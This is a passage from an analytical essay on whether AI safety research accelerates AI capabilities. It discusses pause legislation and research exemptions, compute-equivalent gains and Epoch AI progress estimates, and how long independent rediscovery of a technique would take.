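A government that paused AI development would have to decide which research could continue. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause shows why this is difficult. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and to refocus research on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Hendrycks and Mazeika regard accuracy as a clear example of a capability, so a laboratory could have followed the letter exactly and spent the six months making GPT-4 a better product.

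Existing laws exempt research without trying to separate safety from capability. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. These exemptions depend on the purpose of the work or on who does it. They are easier to administer than a judgement about the work's content, but they apply equally to a university researcher who finds a much more efficient way to train models and one who finds a way to detect deception.

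A compulsory pause, such as the one proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would make the boundary between safety and capabilities research much more important, because companies would have a strong reason to describe their work as safety research. A regulator could borrow the Cooperative AI Foundation's approach and ask what a project mainly contributes. However, a regulator that threatens penalties needs a definition precise enough for a court, whereas a funder can reject a borderline proposal without giving detailed reasons.

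Limiting the size of training runs avoids much of this problem, because inspectors can measure computing power without deciding what the research is for. Safety researchers could continue to work on small models and existing large ones, but they could not train the more capable models that Anthropic considers necessary for studying some dangers. Capabilities researchers could also keep using small models to look for better algorithms, and companies could apply the accumulated improvements to larger training runs when the pause ended. Preventing this would require restrictions on research itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, and that would bring back the problem of defining safety research.

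### What caution costs

Heeding the objection also slows safety research. One commenter on a 2024 proposal to stop most AI safety research estimated that more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. The commenter reasoned that if the two groups were equally skilled, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up AI progress by less than 10%, whereas safety progress would fall by half if safety researchers stopped publishing and worked at half their pace as a result.

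The first figure is an upper limit on the side effects of safety work, because it assumes that everyone switches. Christiano, who used a similar argument to defend his work on RLHF, guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. He thought that even the same number of extra capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%. At the first section's invented rate of risk, safety research as a whole would only have to remove a little over 0.01 points of risk a year to make up for a 1% speed-up.

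These averages give little reason to worry about most projects, but they don't offer the same reassurance about the few findings that Hobbhahn and Chan expected to have most of the impact. If someone can recognise those findings in time, restricting only them would avoid most of the drawbacks of caution.

Another commenter in the 2024 discussion argued that withholding results is not enough to stop ideas from spreading, because employees can leave a safety organisation and take what they know to a less careful company. The commenter wanted safety organisations to have the powers of secret military projects, including the power to threaten staff with decades in prison for revealing secrets. Few researchers would accept such terms, and those who did would have trouble showing anyone else that their results were right. Separate groups would also repeat one another's failed experiments without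 knowing it.

The same commenter hoped to reach people before they entered the field, because they are easier to dissuade when they haven't yet spent thousands of hours preparing for a career in AI safety. But newcomers would struggle to judge the argument, because they know little about which results are already common knowledge in the companies. Most first projects are also too small to affect the pace of AI. Discouragement works best on people who take side effects seriously. If they stay away, the field will have fewer researchers, and a larger share of them will have given the objection little thought.

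## What measurements of AI progress can say about a project's share in it

Nobody can observe the counterfactual speed-up *t* directly, because it compares what happened with a history in which the project never took place. But researchers have measured how much particular techniques improve a model and how fast the field is improving. Together, these measurements can put a limit on *t* for some projects, mainly those that directly improve models.

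### How much computing power a technique is worth

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert both into training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain:

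CEG = C′ / C

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute that a similar model would need to do equally well without the technique. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used 540/62, or about nine, times as much compute, and the compute-equivalent gain is therefore about nine.

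The table gives some of their other estimates. Cost is the one-time compute used for any extra training, as a share of the compute used in the original training.

| Technique | Large gain | Small or no gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on a test of physical common sense | None |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on factual and mathematics questions | None on translation | 0.1% |
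| LATS, an agent program | Over 10 on a programming test | Not estimated | None |
| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language tests | 0.31% |

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own. Those results often gave them only a lower bound, and they do not put much confidence in any single figure. When they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a more recent estimate of roughly 10 for the gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

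The InstructGPT row reflects the dispute over RLHF. Depending on the test, the training improved performance either as much as thousands of times more compute would have or not at all, and the method cannot determine which test matters for the arrival of very powerful AI. The method also fails when a technique lets a model do something it could not do at all before, as some agent programs do, because there is then no sensible *C′*.

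A technique's value can also change with the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in one that is 100,000 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a real case, in which the transformer's gain over the older LSTM is 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that researchers may often discover such techniques in small experiments, where most of the benefit does not yet show. A safety team that tests its method before publishing could therefore measure a gain of only 1.1 times, judge it harmless, and badly underestimate what the method does for a company with far more hardware.

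Compute-equivalent gain measures direct technical gains well. For an idea that others build on, it works only if someone identifies the later technique and decides how much of the gain to credit to the original finding, which was already difficult with induction heads and Mamba. It does not capture investment or tools that help developers avoid failed training runs.

### From a gain to a number of months

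To turn a gain into time, one needs to know how fast the frontier is moving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. On this scale a model's capability depends on its training compute *F* roughly as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

The number *k* says how much extra compute helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. From three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated an average *k* of 0.168. A technique with a given compute-equivalent gain therefore adds *k* × ln(CEG) units, and dividing by 0.55 gives the years the field would need to make up for its absence:

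most time saved, in years = k × ln(CEG) / 0.55

A tenfold gain equals about eight months of progress, or between six and ten months across the three Llama families. A 10% gain equals 11 days. InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain would equal two and a half years if following instructions were all that mattered, but it showed no gain on other tests, and so no progress by those measures.

These figures are upper bounds because they assume that nobody else would ever have found the technique or a substitute. If another group would have had it *d* months later, the speedup is at most *d* months, however large the gain. If that would still have been years before powerful AI, the technique can change when powerful AI arrives only through the effects of the head start, such as earlier revenue or follow-up research.

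The ceiling also falls as the field speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. If the frontier now moves twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold gain equals four months of progress instead of eight. Critics of acceleration may still be concerned, since a month may carry more risk when more progress happens in it.

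### Hardware, algorithms and data

Whether a published idea can do much harm depends partly on how much of AI progress comes from ideas in the first place. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They get this from the yearly rise in *b*, which is 0.297:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

With compute held fixed, that rise would still add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. Both figures are very uncertain. Their range for the sixfold figure is 1 to 50, and for the 0.3 units it is 0.1 to 0.5, or a fifth to nine-tenths of all progress. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates the efficiency gain at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain a year by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

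Anthropic has better data about its own models than any outsider. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that in a single run.

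If Kaplan is right, a leaked or published idea can do more harm than it would in a field limited by hardware, because a rival can apply it to the chips it already has. But rapid algorithmic progress means that many well-paid people are looking for the same ideas, which shortens *d*. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. A small group that reads about a promising method may lack the compute to test it at scale.

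Much of the algorithmic progress in these estimates may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. These multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the other estimates. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also caution that the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not show.

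If their result carries over, the objection applies more to some kinds of safety work than to others. A paper on how attention works could influence only the smaller part of the gain. Evaluators' automatically scored tasks are closer to the larger part, since Epoch AI's newsletter counts spending on training environments as spending on data.

The estimates are weakest for the stage after pretraining, where the disputed safety techniques have most of their effect. RLHF and the training of reasoning models both happen at this stage, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, none of the yearly estimates fully captures progress there. Judging progress by pretraining alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had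 a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137.

### What a trend can detect

In principle, a trend in overall capability reflects every way in which safety work could speed up AI, including extra investment, which appears as extra compute, but one project's effect is hard to find in it. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. A project that brought AI forward by a week over a year would raise the rate by 2%, which is too little for any such method to detect.

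Even a very large change is hard to assign to a cause. In the real data, the same method showed that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but notes that developers began using more compute to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months. The trend does not show how much each contributed, let alone how much any of them owed to earlier work on RLHF or chain of thought.

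Research speedups are hard to measure even with access to a company's records. METR had unusually good access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a question close to how much time a safety tool saves. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to combine it.

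The result also depends on how one divides the credit. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a model in which research needs both labour and compute for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Once Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share falls below 50%. But if the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the compute's contribution too. A safety tool that saved researchers' time would raise the same problem on a smaller scale, and better records would not solve it.

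### How long the second discoverer would have taken

For most techniques, then, the important unknown is *d*, the time until somebody else would have found the same thing or something as good. Historians and sociologists of science have long studied multiple discoveries, in which several people independently discover the same thing. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning later researchers cited them in its place. They concluded that breakthroughs are typically multiple discoveries, which supports the sociologist Robert Merton's view that discoveries arise from historical conditions more than from individual genius.

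Independent discovery looks much rarer under a stricter definition. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes research by Hill and Stein on the structures of proteins. Biologists submit almost every finished structure to a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same structure without relying on either team's later account. Only 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery, close to a figure Hagstrom reported in 1974.

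Li and colleagues' looser definition is probably more relevant to the capability-externality objection. A company that lacked RLHF would have needed only some method that made its models about as useful. The definition's disadvantage is that two papers can replace the same older work and still differ in ways that matter to a developer.

Neither study measures *d*, because publication stops the clock. Once the first team publishes, others read the result and no longer have a chance to find it for themselves. The records therefore show only the rivals who finished in the gap between the first team's discovery and its publication. One can estimate the rest by assuming that rivals finish at a constant rate. If a share *p* of discoveries gains a second discoverer within a gap of length *w*, then:

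average wait for a second discoverer = w / −ln(1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is six months. If half of all discoveries gain a second discoverer in that time, the average wait is about nine months. If only 2.9% do, it is 17 years. The 17-year figure is hard to believe, since a few sought-after proteins probably attract several teams while many attract only one. Li and colleagues found evidence of such unevenness. Merton's model used a Poisson distribution, which would fit if every discovery were equally likely to attract extra discoverers, but the real distribution had a long tail.

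An average for science as a whole is therefore a poor guide to any one finding. A better guide is how many groups were working on the problem and how close they were. Many groups are looking for methods that make chatbots easier to sell, so *d* for such a method is probably months. An unusual insight into how networks store information may have no other group working toward it, and *d* could be years. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online post, advises researchers who want to make a difference to look for discoveries that nobody else is close to making. For a safety researcher worried about side effects, the ideal project has a safety benefit that nobody else is close to producing and a capability gain that several companies are about to find anyway.

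AI's own history offers imperfect evidence about *d*. Several groups found chain of thought independently within a short time, so *d* was small for the basic trick. DeepSeek published its reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1, but by then it knew that the approach worked, and Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that it may have trained partly on other models' outputs. Without OpenAI's example DeepSeek would probably have taken longer, so four months is best treated as a minimum. Secrecy has the opposite effect and makes *d* look larger than it was, because a company that makes a discovery and tells nobody never appears in the record as a second discoverer. AI has nothing like the protein database to reveal such discoveries.

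The wait for a second discoverer can also understate the effect of the first. A reply to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* describes a hypothetical field in which important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, so making next year's discovery this year brings every later one forward by a year. AI research does not seem to follow such a strict order. Patel and Han found that the gains from data and from model design were mostly independent, so a delay in one need not have held up the other. But research on reasoning models did build on earlier findings, and a safety result that opened up a new line of research could have a lasting effect even if *d* were short.

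Looking for second discoverers works best for techniques and ideas. It can also work for development tools if rival companies disclose what they had built. It helps much less with investment, because a product launch is a single event. The nearest equivalent is to guess when another product would have had the same impact, as Christiano did with GPT-4.

### What the number of safety researchers shows

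Christiano's simplest argument for a small *t* was that safety researchers are a small part of the field. The commenter who estimated in 2024 that there were more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher was making a rough guess, and any count depends on who is classed as a safety researcher. The team that built InstructGPT could be counted in either group, and reclassifying a few such teams would change the share considerably.

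The ratio limits the average effect. In the model Tadepalli uses, 10% more research labour with the same compute produces about 5% more progress. Christiano had guessed 3% for the same increase in capabilities researchers. The side effects of safety work should add much less than either figure.

But an average is a poor guide to individual results when a few of them produce most of the progress. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains it studied to two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The finding is extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so it may overstate how concentrated the gains are.

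If two ideas account for most of the progress in some period, and each has a one-in-ten chance of coming from safety research, then safety research has an 81% chance of contributing neither and a 19% chance of contributing at least one. Its average share is still 10%, but its actual share is either nothing or at least half. In the period the 2025 paper covers, it was nothing, since Google researchers developed the transformer for translation and a DeepMind team worked out the better balance. This is reassuring about the past, but two ideas are too few to show that the chance was low.

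Head counts are also a poor guide to investment, because a team's size has little to do with how much money its product or demonstration attracts. Nor do they show which rare finding matters. By the formula above, the tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan feared from solving superposition could bring powerful AI forward by up to eight months if nobody else was close to the same result. At the first section's invented rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per month, the result would have to reduce risk by about 0.8 points to be worth publishing, even if it came from a team of three.
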